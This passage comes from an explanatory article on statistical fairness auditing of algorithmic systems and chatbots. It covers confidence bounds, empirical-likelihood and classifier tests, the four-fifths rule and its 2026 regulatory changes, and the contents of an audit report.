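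A second COMPAS analysis shows how a bound can provide evidence that a non-significant test result does not. The company behind COMPAS had argued that a high-risk rating was no less reliable for Black defendants than for white ones, citing the lack of a significant difference. Cherian and Candès calculated a 90% lower bound on the difference in reoffending among the 2,525 Black and white defendants rated high-risk. By this bound, Black defendants with that rating were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants, which is positive evidence for the company's claim on this metric. The claim also held for several Black subgroups, but not for all.

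These guarantees apply to large samples. In one simulation with a nominal error rate of 10%, Cherian and Candès issued at least one false certificate in 17% of trials with 400 observations, and in 9.5% with 1,600. The method also assumes independent observations. If an audit has 100 outputs per name, the auditor should resample whole names, for the same reason that permutation tests have to shuffle whole names.

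Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) test the gap without resampling in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*. To check whether the true gap could be 5 points, they weight the people in the sample so that the gap is exactly 5 points, keeping the weights as equal as possible. If these weights are still very unequal, a true gap of 5 points is implausible. A statistic measures how unequal they are, and in large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the p-value. When the hypothesis is that the gap is at most 5 points, the statistic is zero if the observed gap is 5 points or less, and otherwise the p-value is half the one from the chi-squared distribution.

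In their simulations, 95% confidence regions from empirical likelihood covered the true values in 93.7% to 95.5% of trials, compared with 89.4% to 93.3% for one version of Cherian and Candès's bootstrap. The basic version of empirical likelihood was not always faster than the bootstrap. With ten groups and 400 observations, it took 5.5 minutes to run 2,000 trials, while the bootstrap took 4.1. A simplified version with a closed formula took about two seconds for 4,000 observations, compared with 50 minutes for the bootstrap. However, the simplified version's coverage fell to about 91% with ten groups and 2,000 observations.

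Auditors should be careful with the word "certified". The main certification procedure of Tang and colleagues tests the hypothesis that all gaps are exactly zero, and returns "Model fairness certified" whenever the p-value is not below the significance level. But failing to reject that hypothesis does not show that the model is fair. A model that selected 7 of 10 people from one group and 4 of 10 from another would pass, and a company could improve its chances of passing by supplying fewer records. The same method can test the hypothesis that a gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and only rejecting that hypothesis justifies a certificate.

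### Choosing between the two kinds of test

The auditor should use a tolerance test instead of the classifier test if the output is a yes/no decision and the auditor cares about a few groups listed in advance. Independence then means that the groups have equal rates of yes decisions, so a classifier would reveal nothing beyond what comparing those rates shows. The same is true of a score that the company only compares with one fixed cut-off. The auditor also needs a tolerance test whenever the audit is meant to clear a model.

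For texts, or scores that different users threshold at different points, tolerances and a classifier test work better together. The auditor can set tolerances for obviously important metrics, such as refusal rates or graded accuracy, and use the classifier to look for differences that nobody listed. If the test rejects independence and the auditor finds a pattern in the training half, they can turn that pattern into a metric and report the gap between groups on the held-out half, with a confidence interval. A reader can judge "women get step-by-step instructions 9 percentage points less often" much more easily than a classifier's accuracy.

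The auditor has to choose the tolerance by judging how much a gap matters in practice, because statistics can't determine it. A five-point gap may be trivial in the length of a greeting and unacceptable in the approval of emergency loans. If the auditor accepts some factors as legitimate grounds for different outputs, the tolerance should apply to gaps among people with the same factors. The auditor also has to fix the tolerance before seeing the results, because afterward they could choose one wide enough to accept almost any gap.

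### What the rules ask for

The best-known legal threshold is the US 80% rule, also called the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Agencies compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate, and generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Across all positions, the pymetrics models recommended Black applicants at 0.90 times the rate of white applicants, so they would pass.

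The ratio alone is a poor guide in small samples. If everybody has a 50% chance of selection and there are ten applicants in each of two groups, the ratio of the groups' selection rates falls below four fifths 56% of the time. Under the guidelines, a difference that crosses the four-fifths threshold may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and a smaller difference may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. To apply the guidelines properly, an auditor needs a statistical test as well as the ratio. For yes/no selections, testing the difference between two rates is the simplest test of independence, so the guidelines already accept an independence test, though they don't require a classifier.

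A bound on total variation distance doesn't determine the ratio of the groups' selection rates. If a classifier shows that two groups' selection rates differ by at least 6.3 percentage points and the higher rate is 50%, the ratio is at most 0.87, which may be above the threshold. If the higher rate is 20%, the ratio is at most 0.69.

On June 9, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The department said the guidelines pressured employers to racially discriminate by making them liable for unequal outcomes, whatever their likely intent. Effective July 31, OPM, the federal personnel office, removed the guidelines from its hiring rules but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related. NT Lakis expects the removal to have limited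 practical impact on private employers.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, is preparing to withdraw them too. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and left other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines. As of early December, the EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule.

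National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the DOJ's opinion doesn't amend Title VII and leaves private and state-law claims over disparate impact in place. US employers therefore still have reason to measure gaps, but a ratio above four fifths offers them less reassurance than it did when the agencies supported the rule.

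New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the same kind of ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require a p-value or confidence interval, so a published ratio of 0.57 may come from 20 people or 20,000. An auditor can add an independence test but can't use it to replace the required ratios.

The EU AI Act takes a third approach for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring and credit scoring. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to detect and reduce them, and document the system's performance, including, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. These duties did not yet apply in late 2026. The Act does not specify a statistical test or an acceptable gap. A classifier test could serve as part of a provider's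 evidence, but no provision of the Act makes passing one sufficient.

### What the report should state

A reader needs nine facts to interpret the result. The examples continue the hypothetical audit of chatbot answers, in which the classifier was right 55% of the time.

- The population that the result applies to, including the model version, the period and the wording of the requests. "Answers by version 3.1 to English questions about housing benefits, March 2026."
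- How the records got into the sample, and who chose them. "We wrote 4,000 requests and assigned women's and men's names at random." If the company selected the records, the report should say so next to the result.
- What counts as one observation, and how the auditor dealt with related outputs. "Each request and each full name appears once."
- Where the attribute comes from. Here it is the sex that a name suggests. With inferred labels, the report should give the error rates and say whether the errors are related to the outputs.
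- The classifier, the features it saw, anything the auditor masked, and how the auditor split the data. "Boosted decision trees on 200 word counts and one embedding, names masked, trained on 2,000 answers and tested on the other 2,000."
- How the auditor calibrated the p-value. "Classifier held fixed, 4,999 shuffles of the held-out labels, seed chosen in advance, p = 0.0002." If there are legitimate factors, the report should list them and explain how the shuffling respected them.
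- The number of tests, including looks at earlier data and versions that the auditor dropped. "One of two planned tests, each at the 2.5% level."
- The smallest effect that the audit could reliably detect. With 2,000 balanced answers and a single test at the 5% level, power reaches 80% when the classifier's true accuracy is 52.8%, a separation of 5.6 points. At the 2.5% level, it takes 53.1%, or 6.3 points. The report should also say whether the full procedure found a planted difference of about that size.
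- A bound on the size of the dependence, with its confidence level. "The distributions of answers to women and men differ by at least 6.3 percentage points (95% confidence)." After a failure to reject, the report should give the upper limit for this classifier and the confidence interval for each named metric, and should not call the model independent or fair.
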